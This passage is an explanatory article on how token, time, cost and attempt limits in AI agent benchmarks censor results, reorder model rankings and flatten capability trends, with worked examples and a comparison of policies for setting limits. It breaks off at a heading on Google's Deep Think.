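# Resource limits in AI benchmarks and their effect on measured capability

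## What a resource limit is and how it enters a score

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for scoring the results, that evaluators use to compare models. Early benchmarks for language models mostly consisted of questions that a model answered in one reply. Many current ones test agents, which are models that work through a task step by step for minutes or hours, running commands and reading the output. An agent that has not found the solution can go on indefinitely, so the evaluator has to decide when to stop it. A resource limit is any maximum that a benchmark sets on the text, time, memory, processors, money or attempts a model may use on a task. The limit sets the model's budget, which is the amount of the resource it may use on one task.

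A resource limit is binding when it changes the score because some of the runs it stops would otherwise have succeeded. Some limits affect the score much more than others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six language models far higher token limits than evaluators usually allow. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, raising the limit from the usual 64,000 tokens (units of text) to 5 million increased the average score by about 12 percentage points, though the gain varied widely between models. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, raising it from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added 0.3 points. The lower limit was therefore binding on Humanity's Last Exam but, at least in this set-up, barely binding on HealthBench.

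### How an agent benchmark runs

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as a single test with specified inputs and success criteria. Terminal-Bench, a widely used benchmark of command-line work such as compiling code or configuring a system, has 89 tasks. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each has an instruction in ordinary language, a container (an isolated computing environment with its own files and programs), a suite of tests and a reference solution.

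The model only reads and writes text. The software around it, called the scaffold or harness, lets it act. The scaffold sends the model the instruction and a list of tools, such as a command line or a Python interpreter. The model replies, usually with a command, which the scaffold runs in the container. The scaffold then adds the output to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. This cycle repeats until the model submits its work or reaches a limit. A program called the checker then marks the result by running tests on the container in its final state. The model's own account of its work does not count. In Anthropic's example, an agent may end by saying that it has booked a flight, but success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

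Each pass through the cycle is a turn, in which the model is called once and produces one reply. Models read and write text in tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take in at one call. The smallest window among the models that McFadyen and colleagues tested was 200,000 tokens. When a conversation nears the context window's limit, a scaffold can replace the older parts with a summary, which is called compaction, and the run continues.

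Because the scaffold sends the whole conversation back at every turn, the model reads the same text repeatedly. Total tokens (everything the model reads and writes) therefore grow much faster than output tokens (everything it writes, including its reasoning). Suppose a run starts with 2,000 tokens of instructions and each turn adds 1,000 more, half from the model and half from its tools. After 100 turns, the conversation is about 100,000 tokens long and still fits in a 200,000-token window. The model has written 50,000 tokens and read 5.15 million, for a total of 5.2 million. A limit of "500,000 tokens" would end this run in its 30th turn if the evaluator means total tokens, and around its 1,000th if they mean output tokens.

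### Why evaluators set limits

Inspect is the evaluation software of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). *Setting Limits*, part of its manual, advises limiting runs because a model may keep working with no realistic prospect of finishing, and because a command it starts may hang forever.

Cost is another reason to limit resources. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported an average cost of around $10, and a maximum below $60, for runs of up to 50 million total tokens. These costs add up because evaluators need many tasks and several attempts at each. At that average, five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in one AISI cyber set would cost about $3,550 per model.

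Limits also make scores comparable. If one laboratory lets its agent work for an hour and another for a day, their scores can differ for reasons unrelated to the models. Anthropic wrote in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) that agents with different budgets and time limits "aren't taking the same test". A published limit also lets others repeat the measurement, which they can't do if someone stopped the original run at an arbitrary point.

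For several years, resource limits had little effect on measured capability. AISI found that many older models plateaued quickly because they lost track of where they were, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly over long stretches, so a larger budget mostly added expense. A plateau is the part of the curve of score against budget where more budget adds almost nothing to the score. If a model has already reached its plateau when the limit stops it, the limit barely affects its score. On cyber tasks, AISI dates the change to November 2025. Since then, recent models have made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than the field's typical settings.

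### The kinds of limit

Evaluators usually set several limits at once, and a run ends at whichever it reaches first. The main kinds, each with a value from a real evaluation, are these:

- Total tokens over the whole run. AISI allowed 50 million per attempt in its cyber tests.
- Output tokens per call. This limit caps a single reply and not the run; a model that reaches it loses the end of that reply. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), a paper on software for long agent tasks, set it at 65,536 for Terminal-Bench 2.1.
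- Turns. The security company Irregular, which ran its own cyber tasks alongside AISI's, allowed 1,000. A limit on messages is stricter than the same number of turns, since one turn often produces several messages (the model's reply, then the output of each tool it used).
- Wall-clock time. *LongHorizon-Harness* gave each attempt five hours. Inspect can also count working time alone, leaving out the minutes that a run spends waiting for a busy server.
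- Memory. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends an amount for each task. Anthropic, after trying six settings, judged a ceiling of three times the recommended amount to be a reasonable compromise.
- Processors and threads. A thread is one stream of instructions within a program, and the number of processors determines how many threads can advance at the same moment. Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends processors per task as well, and Anthropic's six settings ran from exactly the recommended resources to no cap. A shortage of processors usually slows a program down without ending it, so the run then meets its time limit instead.
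- Money. The original paper on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, capped each run at $2, according to the survey of published set-ups by McFadyen and colleagues. At the other extreme, METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, allowed up to $10,000 a run when it asked agents to speed up the training of a language model, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports.
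- Submissions, meaning answers that a model may hand in during one run. Many evaluations accept one. McFadyen and colleagues accepted 999.
- Length of the longest task. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) describes a set of tasks that take people between one second and 16 hours. This maximum lies in the test and not in the run, but it too caps what a score can show.

Evaluators often use two measures when they discuss attempts and task length, pass@k and the time horizon. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, so it rises with k. If an agent solves a task in half of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@3 is 87.5%. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. *Measuring AI Ability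 to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed this measure and put the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. The time horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains.

### One run, stopped at its limit

Suppose the run in the token example above, with its limit of 500,000 total tokens, is an attempt at a task that Anthropic uses as an illustration. The agent has to fix a login system that lets people in when the password field is empty. It passes if the system rejects two test logins, one with an empty password and one with no password value at all.

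The agent takes ten turns to read the code and reproduce the fault. By turn 20 it has a fix that passes the empty-password test, but the other test still fails. The agent traces that failure to a different file and, in turn 30, writes that it will change that file next. In the same turn, the count passes 500,000.

When a run reaches its limit, Inspect ends it early and scores whatever exists at that point, rather than treating the limit as an error. AISI notes that such runs are nearly always marked incorrect. In this example, one test passes and the other fails, and the run scores 0 because the task requires both. An agent that spent 30 turns on the wrong approach would also score 0, as would one that confidently submitted a useless repair after five turns.

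### Censoring, truncation and saturation

That zero shows only that the model did not solve the task within 500,000 tokens, not that it cannot solve it. Let κ be the number of tokens at which a run first reaches a correct answer, with κ = ∞ if it never would. Under a limit B, the run scores 1 if κ ≤ B and 0 otherwise, and the benchmark score is the share of runs with κ ≤ B. A zero from a run that stops at the limit therefore establishes only that κ > B. Inability would mean κ = ∞, which no single finite run can prove.

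McFadyen and colleagues build their score curves this way, by varying B. Such a curve can never fall, because a success counts from the moment the model reaches it. If the checker marks only the last answer, the curve can fall, since models sometimes revise a correct answer into a worse one, as they did on HealthBench.

In statistics, an observation is censored if it stops before the outcome is known. For example, when a medical study ends after five years, the researchers know that the surviving patients lived for more than five years, but not how much longer they will live. Similarly, a run stopped at its limit does not prove that the model is unable to do the task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* refers to "token-censored" success rates and treats a score that is still rising when the evaluation stops as a lower bound.

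Some zeros come from runs that hit the resource limit and others from runs that failed within it, and the proportion differs greatly between benchmarks. McFadyen and colleagues recorded why each run ended. In one of their two conditions, the scaffold told the model whether each answer was right. On Terminal-Bench, with 10 million tokens per run, 65.8% of the runs in that condition succeeded, 21.0% ended because the model kept repeating an answer, and 13.2% used up the budget. If the runs that ended in repeated answers are counted as failures, the score with no token limit would be between 65.8%, if none of the runs that used up the budget would have succeeded, and 79.0%, if all of them would have. On SWE-Bench Pro, with 30 million tokens per run, only 0.3% of runs used up the budget, so the range is 68.7% to 69.0%. Both ranges could be too narrow, because ending a run after repeated answers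 also cuts it short, and the model might in principle have found a new idea on its next try.

Truncation is a different defect, in which cases are missing from the data altogether. An evaluator truncates the data by deleting every run that reached a limit, perhaps believing this is fairer than scoring those runs zero. Deleting the 13.2% of Terminal-Bench runs that were stopped would raise the score from 65.8% to 75.8% (65.8 out of the remaining 86.8). A benchmark also truncates its data at the length of its longest task. If that task takes 16 hours, the data contain no successes or failures on 40-hour tasks.

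A benchmark as a whole is saturated when models solve nearly all of its tasks, so it no longer distinguishes between them. This can happen even when every run finishes well within its budget and every outcome is recorded, because the benchmark lacks tasks hard enough for the models to fail.

### Telling the causes apart in a results table

A new model that scores the same as its predecessor may have run out of budget on the same hard tasks. It may also have lost runs to faults in the environment. When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 on its own cluster, as many as 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability to solve the tasks. A brief spike in memory use could kill a container. These runs are censored too, but at a point the evaluators did not choose, and a larger token budget would not have prevented the failures.

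A benchmark can also lack tasks that are hard enough for the model. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model solves and tasks that it fails. The set METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, 31 of which would take people eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). The journalist Timothy B. Lee describes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) how Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, solved some of the hardest tasks. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable on that set. Its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), came in November and added tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue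 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

An evaluator who kept the run logs can usually tell from them whether the budget or the environment ended a run. Inspect stores the number of turns, the token limit and the tokens used for each run. To find out whether the tasks were too short, the evaluator has to count how many of the longest tasks in the set the model still fails, because the log of a successful run doesn't contain that information.

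## How a fixed limit hides differences between models

A published benchmark score is one point on a score curve, which gives a model's score at every budget. McFadyen and colleagues build the curve from single runs. If run i has a final score of sᵢ (1 or 0 on a pass-or-fail task) and first reaches it after κᵢ tokens, the curve of that run is

Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 if κᵢ > t.

This curve has at most one step. The curve for the whole benchmark is the mean over all N runs:

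S(t) = (1/N) · Σᵢ Sᵢ(t).

Under a limit of B tokens, the benchmark score is S(B). A reader who has only that number can't tell whether the curve is flat at B or still rising, and two models with the same S(B) can have very different curves on either side of B. In a review of ways to measure agents' ability, METR (2026) describes a score at one fixed expenditure as the typical way to report evaluations. METR considers such a score sufficient for most purposes if the curve reliably levels off at a fairly low budget, but less useful if scores keep rising at high budgets.

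Evaluators can measure scores at many budgets with one set of runs by giving each run a high limit and recording when it reached a solution. They can then calculate the score at any lower budget, provided that unsolved tasks stay in the denominator. *DecompGym* (2026), a benchmark in which models design algorithms that break large problems into smaller ones, does this for both time and token budgets. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) does it for open-ended problems, where a solution can keep improving. It gave each agent system 100 million tokens on each of fourteen problems, in five separate sessions, and recorded the score of every submission and the tokens used so far.

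The shortcut assumes that the agent would have worked the same way under a lower limit. METR notes that a person who expects to work for a day will choose a different strategy from one who expects to work for a week. Likewise, an agent that knows it has 50 million tokens may hold back an answer it would have submitted under a limit of 5 million. To compare scaffolds, METR (2026) drew curves that count every run unfinished at a given token amount as a failure, partly to see whether agents running out of tokens "panic" and submit many solutions right at the end. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, noticed that some curves in an earlier METR chart rise in this way at the end. He inferred that those models had still been making progress during what looked like a plateau. In such cases, the curve is too low at the budgets just before the rise.

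### Ten tasks and two models

Suppose an evaluator runs two models once on each of a benchmark's ten tasks. The newer model solves nine of them, using 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.5, 3, 6, 12, 25 and 60 million tokens, and would never solve the tenth. The older model solves only the first six, using the same number of tokens on each as the newer model, and would never solve the other four.

With a limit of 1 million tokens, both models solve three of the ten tasks. With a limit of 10 million, both solve six. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would report 60% for each model and might reasonably conclude that the newer one was no improvement. With a limit of 100 million, the newer model solves nine tasks and the older one still solves six. The difference would first have appeared at 12 million tokens.

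In this example, each task takes roughly twice as many tokens as the one before, so each doubling of the budget adds about one success until the model has completed every task it can do. AISI observed the same pattern in its cyber tests, where each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same absolute amount. The example also assumes that a given task always takes the same number of tokens. This is a mild simplification, because Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues found in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* that the number of tokens before success varies little between runs of the same task when measured on a logarithmic scale. A benchmark curve can therefore look smooth even though it combines many steep task curves that rise at different budgets.

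Models may differ in which tasks they find easy. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set. Two models that both score 60% may therefore have solved different tasks, and a single score would not show that difference at any budget.

*Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) reports a small example of a tie that disappeared at a larger budget. It compared agents on two hardware configurations, one with a single node (one computer) and one with two, under a cap on output tokens. On one group of tasks, with a cap of 115,000 tokens, the single-node configuration passed 1 of 48 runs because the agent used up its budget before writing anything, and the two-node configuration did no better. With a cap of 230,000, the single-node configuration passed 32 of 62 runs and the two-node configuration passed 9 of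 10, though ten runs are too few to tell how large the gap is.

The same experiment gives some evidence on whether agents plan around their limits. In a control batch, the researchers told the agent that it had 115,000 tokens but actually allowed 230,000. It passed all 4 runs, on tasks where it had previously passed 1 of 8. Adding a count of the remaining tokens to every tool result made no significant difference. The limit seems to have affected this agent only by ending its runs. Scores at lower limits can be read from one long run only if this is true. However, the samples are very small, and other agents may adjust how they work to the limit.

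A low limit can also reveal a difference that a high one would hide. If two models both solve all ten tasks by 100 million tokens, they score the same at that limit, but at 5 million one may have solved eight and the other four. Some evaluators lower the limit for this reason. METR cites an AISI analysis that kept a cap of 2.5 million tokens because, without it, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate time horizons. Such a limit separates models by how many tokens they need, so the scores don't show everything each model can do.

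### When the ranking depends on the budget

The models' ranking can also reverse. Suppose the older model in the ten-task example solves the same six tasks as before but uses one fifth as many tokens: 0.04, 0.08, 0.16, 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2 million. The newer model is unchanged.

| Token limit | Newer model | Older model, same cost | Older model, one fifth of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
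| 10 million | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| 100 million | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The cheaper older model leads at 1 million tokens, ties at 10 million and trails at 100 million. All three results are correct, but if an evaluator reports only one, the choice of limit determines which model, if either, appears better.

Crossings like this occur in practice. Ord reads a METR chart of time horizon against tokens as showing that OpenAI's o1 does better at small token budgets than the later o3 or GPT-5. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) may contain another example. It has 108 computer-use tasks, such as filing an expense claim across several applications, with a median human time of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of them in its strongest setting. GPT-5.5 levelled off near 13%, but used less than a fifth as many tokens. If both models were limited to the number of tokens GPT-5.5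 used, GPT-5.5 could well do better.

The ranking can also depend on which resource the evaluator limits. In *DecompGym*, models that tie on success differ in agent time, but ranking the models by recorded tokens gives a different order. When allowed to reflect between attempts, Claude Sonnet 5 used an average of 133,300 tokens per problem, up from 105,100 without reflection, but took less agent time. Reflection would therefore put it at a disadvantage under a tight token limit but help it under a tight time limit.

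Token counts are not fully comparable between companies. *DecompGym* uses each provider's own definitions of cached input (text the provider has already processed and can reuse) and reasoning tokens. *When Agents Slow Down* considers two accounting methods and notes that switching between them moves a curve sideways on a logarithmic axis without changing its shape. If one provider's method counts twice as many tokens as another's for the same work, a fixed token limit allows its model half as much work, and the point where the two models' curves cross also moves.

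### Why a limit stops the longest tasks first

Tasks that take people longer tend to use more tokens. AISI examined this relationship on 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of its own cyber tasks, plotting the fewest tokens any agent in its data used to succeed at each task against the time a skilled person would need. The software results cover 20 models released between March 2023 and December 2025, and the cyber results cover 11 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. The points follow a power law with considerable scatter and a fitted exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. AISI roughly estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person one minute, millions on one that takes an hour and billions on one that takes a week.

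AISI's description doesn't make clear whether the exponent applies to human time or to tokens, and this has to be settled before anyone uses it. If tokens grow as human time to the power of 0.7 to 1.0, then a task 60 times as long needs at most 60 times as many tokens. If a one-minute task takes 5,000 tokens, an hour-long task would need at most 300,000 and a 40-hour task at most 12 million. Both are far below the millions and billions that AISI gives.

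The other reading is that human time grows as tokens to the power of 0.7 to 1.0. At 0.7, tokens grow as human time to the power of 1/0.7, or about 1.43. If a minute of human time again takes 5,000 tokens, an hour takes about 1.7 million and a 40-hour week about 340 million. The figure for the week is still below a billion by a factor of three, but under the first reading it is below by a factor of more than 80. If AISI's token counts are right, human time therefore grows roughly as tokens to the power of 0.7.

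An exponent below 1 in this direction means that longer tasks need more tokens per hour of human work. An eight-hour task would need about 20 times as many tokens as a one-hour task, while Ord points out that a human engineer costs about eight times as much. An evaluator who allows a fixed number of tokens per hour of human time would therefore still stop the longest tasks too early.

The relation also gives an estimate of the longest task on which a success can appear at all under a given limit. Let h be the human time for a task and T the tokens an agent needs to solve it, so that

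h = c · T^0.7,

where c is a constant. A run can succeed under a limit B only if T ≤ B. The longest visible task is then

h_max(B) = c · B^0.7.

If the evaluator multiplies the limit by 20, the constant cancels out and

h_max(20B) / h_max(B) = 20^0.7 ≈ 8.1.

A 20-fold budget therefore extends the longest visible task about 8-fold. To double it, the evaluator needs about 2.7 times as many tokens. With the assumed 5,000 tokens for a one-minute task, the formula gives these lengths:

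| Token limit | Longest visible task, in human time |
|---|---|
| 2.5 million | 1.3 hours |
| 10 million | 3.4 hours |
| 50 million | 10.5 hours |
| 1 billion | 86 hours, or about two working weeks |

These figures are calculated, not measured. They assume that an agent always succeeds once it has spent enough tokens, and that the time a human would need determines how many tokens are enough. Neither assumption is quite true. Agents also fail for other reasons, so success rates fall gradually on long tasks instead of dropping suddenly, and no budget lets a model complete a task it lacks the skill for. Some long tasks also take fewer tokens than the formula predicts. For AISI's cyber range The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, the formula predicts around 125 million tokens. AISI reports that no model finished it with less than 30 million, which is still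 a lot but only about a quarter of the prediction.

AISI fitted the relation to the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task. An ordinary run needs more, so the task lengths in the table are probably too long. The 8-fold ratio still holds if ordinary runs use the same multiple of that minimum at every task length, but it depends on the exponent. With an exponent of 1.0, a budget 20 times as large would make the longest visible task 20 times as long. The data also leave out tasks that no agent solved, some of which may have needed too many tokens, so the fit may understate the tokens that long tasks require. AISI has tested the relation only on software and cyber tasks and expects that it may shift as models improve.

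Even so, two other observations roughly fit the formula. When AISI raised the limit on its cyber tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the estimated time horizon of the best current models grew about sevenfold, close to the eightfold increase the formula gives. And on MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch in which models recreate existing software, one recent model used up to 1 billion tokens and got further than its predecessors on work that AISI says would have taken an engineer weeks.

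### How a limit bends a trend line

A trend line compares models released at different times, so a limit distorts it when the limit takes more successes from some models than from others. Write S(∞) for the score a model would reach with no limit, and M(B) = S(∞) − S(B) for the part of that score it loses at a limit of B. Then

measured gain = true gain − (M_new(B) − M_old(B)).

The measured gain is too small when the limit removes more successes from the newer model than from the older one, and too large in the opposite case. In the original ten-task example, a limit of 10 million tokens removes three of the newer model's successes and none of the older model's, so the measured gain is zero instead of three.

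A fixed token limit flattens the measured trend over several generations of models. Suppose a company releases a model every six months, and the longest tasks that its five successive models can do take people 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours. By the arithmetic above, a limit of 10 million tokens would prevent the models from finishing tasks that take people more than about 3.4 hours. The measured lengths would be 1, 2, 3.4, 3.4 and 3.4 hours, and progress would seem to stop with the third model. With 50 million tokens, they would be 1, 2, 4, 8 and 10.5 hours, so the limit would lower only the fifth model's result. Real trends flatten more gradually because token use varies between tasks and models.

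AISI's cyber results show a milder version of this effect. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. The doubling times were 40 to 50 days at the higher limit and 67 to 91 days at the lower one, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. A year is a short period for fitting a trend, so the exact rates are less reliable than the direction of the difference.

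McFadyen and colleagues separated the improvement between model generations into three parts. Reach is the proportion of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent runs. Reliability is how often it solves those tasks, and efficiency is how many output tokens it needs for them. Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks and greater reliability on five. On four of the six, the gains in reach skewed towards harder tasks, significantly so on three. If harder tasks also need more tokens, as AISI's relation suggests for long tasks, a low token limit prevents many of the newer models' extra successes.

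A low limit can also overstate progress when a newer model is more efficient. Take the newer model from the ten-task example and suppose its successor solves the same nine tasks with a quarter of the tokens. At 1 million tokens the successor scores five to its predecessor's three, and at 10 million it scores eight to six. At 100 million both score nine. The saving may be worth a lot to someone who pays for the tokens, but at the lower limits it looks like the ability to solve two more tasks.

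Savings of this sort are common. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models used fewer output tokens on four of their six benchmarks, and the pattern was much the same when they compared only tasks that every model could solve. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did better than GPT-5.1-Codex on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, with 30% fewer thinking tokens at the same effort setting. How much a saving adds to a score depends on the slope of the curve at the limit. It adds nothing where the curve is flat, but where each doubling of the budget adds 10 percentage points, as in the ten-task example, using 30% fewer tokens is equivalent to about half a doubling and adds about 5 points.

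Which effect is larger depends on the models and tasks, and the evidence does not show that either is larger in general. On AISI's cyber tasks, newer models improved strongly in both reach and efficiency, and the steeper trend at 50 million tokens indicates that the gains in reach outweighed the gains in efficiency there. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, found that over time the curves shift upward and the largest useful token budget grows, while the gain per token shows no consistent trend. A growing useful budget makes flattening more likely, since a limit that was ample for earlier models becomes too low for later ones. The opposite distortion seems most likely between closely related models, where an update mostly reduces the number of tokens needed, and on benchmarks whose tasks older models could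 already solve with more tokens.

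## Deciding what the score is for

In the ten-task example, the newer model lost to, tied with or beat its cheaper predecessor, depending on the limit. An evaluator can't choose between these results without deciding what the score is for. A company choosing a model for customer service needs to know what the model can do at a price the company will pay. A government worried about cyberattacks needs to know what the same model can do for someone who will spend far more.

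Evaluators can set the limit at a fixed, modest amount, at the point where the score stops rising, at the most a determined user could afford, or at an amount tied to the cost of hiring a person to do the same task.

### A fixed, modest limit

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) made an early and influential case for controlling cost. The researchers re-ran three coding agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and compared them with much simpler methods. When its code fails the example tests, each agent uses an elaborate strategy, such as debugging the program, searching through alternatives or reflecting on its mistake. One of the simpler methods, which the researchers call warming, just asks the model again, up to five times, with a little more randomness each time.

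Warming was about as accurate as the best of the three agents. Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. Readers who saw only the accuracy scores could easily have credited debugging and reflection with gains that simple repetition also achieves. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that evaluators should control for cost even if they care only about finding better agent designs, because retrying raises accuracy even though researchers learn nothing from it. They cite AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, whose accuracy rose from near zero without retries to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million.

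Evaluators can control for cost without a low cap by plotting accuracy against cost, as Kapoor and colleagues do. A low cap is the cheapest method, though, and it makes repeated runs affordable. At $4 per task, one pass through the more than 2,000 tasks of SWE-bench could cost over $8,000, and Kapoor and colleagues suspect that such bills are why agent evaluations rarely include error bars. A low cap can also keep a benchmark from saturating, which is why AISI kept one.

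ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, rewards low spending for a different reason. It considers efficiency part of intelligence. In the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a system that solves a task by blindly trying many options counts as less intelligent than one that quickly works out the rules. The benchmark consists of small games without instructions, and it compares the number of actions a system needs with the number people need.

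However, limiting one resource does not limit the others. ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions that affect the game, not reasoning, tool calls or retries inside the model, so a model could write a million tokens before each move without losing points. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* partly makes up for this by plotting scores against cost per task and leaving out systems that cost $10,000 or more to run.

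The choice of unit also determines whether scores stay comparable over the years. A dollar limit loosens as prices fall. MIRI's post on inference scaling estimates that the cost of reaching a given level on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, falls about 73-fold a year at the median. At that rate, work that costs $10 this year would cost about 14 cents next year. The estimate is shaky (other ways of averaging gave 27-fold and 32,000-fold), but any of these rates would make a dollar limit much looser within a year. Kapoor and colleagues therefore advise against dollar costs for scientific questions, but recommend them for choosing a product. For products, they also want evaluators to publish token counts so that readers can recalculate the cost at current prices.

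Dollar costs can also include money wasted on technical faults. The puzzle-solving system in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) cost $19.69 per task on the public tasks and $38.99 on the semi-private ones, where it scored slightly lower. The paper attributes the difference in cost mostly to unreliable servers. Even in the cheaper run, only 2,216 of 14,106 calls to one model succeeded, and retries can cost money without contributing to the answer. Under a limit of $25 per task, the system's average cost would have been within the limit on the public tasks and over it on the semi-private ones.

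Someone choosing a product also needs a benchmark that resembles the intended use. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of NovelQA, which asks a model all its questions about a novel at once. Users would more likely ask them one at a time, and a model that reads the whole novel would have to process it again for each question. A system that looks up only the relevant passages costs half as much as such a model on the benchmark, but less than a twentieth as much when the questions come separately. A spending cap on NovelQA would therefore hide most of the lookup system's advantage.

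The main objection to a modest limit is that newer models may be able to do much more with greater resources. The Grand Prize in ARC Prize's 2025 competition required a score of 85% on ARC-AGI-2 at about $2.50 per task. The winning team reached 24%. Google later reported 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think, a score that ARC Prize verified outside the competition. The cost limit doesn't explain the whole gap, since the competition also bans internet access, which rules out the large commercial models, and uses a different set of private tasks. Still, someone who saw only the competition result would have badly underestimated what AI systems could do on these puzzles.

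A defender of the modest limit can accept this. The score measures how much the system achieves within that limit, and it misleads only people who take it for the most the system can achieve.

### A limit at the plateau

An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can achieve can raise the limit until the score stops rising. METR calls the result the score at the practical plateau, and its original time-horizon study gave models enough tokens for their success rates to level off. If the score really has leveled off, one number is enough. Two laboratories with different budgets will get about the same score as long as both budgets are large enough to reach the plateau, and changes in price won't affect it.

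Many scores level off as budgets grow. ARC Prize tests some models at several reasoning levels and finds that their scores typically flatten as reasoning increases. The flattening is even clearer on HealthBench, where a budget hundreds of times larger added 0.3 points.

The approach fails when there is no plateau, and a careless definition can make one appear where none exists. Suppose a score rises by 5 percentage points with each doubling of the budget, as in

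S(B) = a + 5 · log₂ B,

where B is the budget in millions of tokens and a is the score at 1 million. Going from 1 million to 2 million tokens adds 5 points. Going from 32 million to 64 million also adds 5 points, but now that is only 0.16 points per extra million. An evaluator who stops when another million tokens adds less than half a point would stop at about 14 million and report a plateau, although 28 million tokens would add another 5 points. Evaluators should therefore check for flatness per doubling and not per token.

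AISI found roughly this shape on its cyber tasks, about 8% of which were solved only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI adds that METR's results suggest such gains may not continue on all software engineering tasks, so the plateau policy may work in one field and fail in another.

Even a real plateau depends on the scaffold as well as the model, so a better scaffold might make scores rise again. AISI's agents needed compaction to use 50 million tokens, and AISI could not say precisely how much of the gain came from the scaffold and how much from the model.

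A plateau score also doesn't include the cost of reaching it. One model may level off at 60% after 1 million tokens and another at 62% after 100 million, and few buyers would prefer the second. The evaluator can show this difference by reporting where each plateau begins. If a model's score never levels off, the evaluator has to choose the end point on some other basis, such as how much a particular user could spend.

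### The largest budget a determined user could afford

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has called for evaluating models at much higher budgets. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 talk at the machine learning conference ICML, he argued that single-number benchmarks obscure trends that matter for both capability and safety. He proposed plotting performance against compute, and safety frameworks that account for realistic high-compute use.

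Brown had made the safety argument in posts that Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* quotes. A model's performance depends on inference compute, the computation it uses when it runs. Users can buy more of it and build scaffolds that use it, so anyone willing to pay and do the work can already get capabilities beyond those of a released product. Yet most companies wrote their safety frameworks around 2023, before extra inference helped much. Brown suggests asking what a model would score if someone spent $1,000 on inference with a really good scaffold.

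This matters most where a score triggers a safety measure. In a hypothetical example from AISI, a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens "might reach 30%" at 50 million, which could take it past a threshold used in a risk assessment. The score would have to rise by about 5.4 percentage points with each of the roughly 4.6 doublings between those budgets. AISI and Irregular did find in their tests that larger budgets let recent models solve some tasks for the first time. This shows that a low limit can hide a dangerous capability, but not how often a model would cross a particular threshold.

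Kapoor and colleagues' objection to retrying has little force here. Retrying may be scientifically uninteresting, but an attacker who breaks in on the hundredth attempt has still broken in. At AISI's average of about $10 per run, $1,000 would pay for about 100 attempts. If each attempt at a particular task has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%.

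A model that scores 5% on a benchmark may have a 5% chance of solving each task, or it may always solve one task in 20 and never solve the other 19. More attempts help only in the first case, and an evaluator needs results for each task to tell the two apart. An attacker who relies on repeated attempts also has to be able to recognise the one that worked, and 99 failures may alert the target.

This policy is weak because "determined user" doesn't imply any particular budget. A lone criminal might spend $1,000 and a state might spend millions. High budgets are also expensive to test. At $1,000 per task, running one model once through 71 tasks would cost $71,000. Evaluators can reduce the cost by specifying the attacker and spending the full budget only on tasks relevant to the threshold. They would also have to find good scaffolds, since a large budget helps little if the agent loses track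 of its work.

### What Google published about Deep Think

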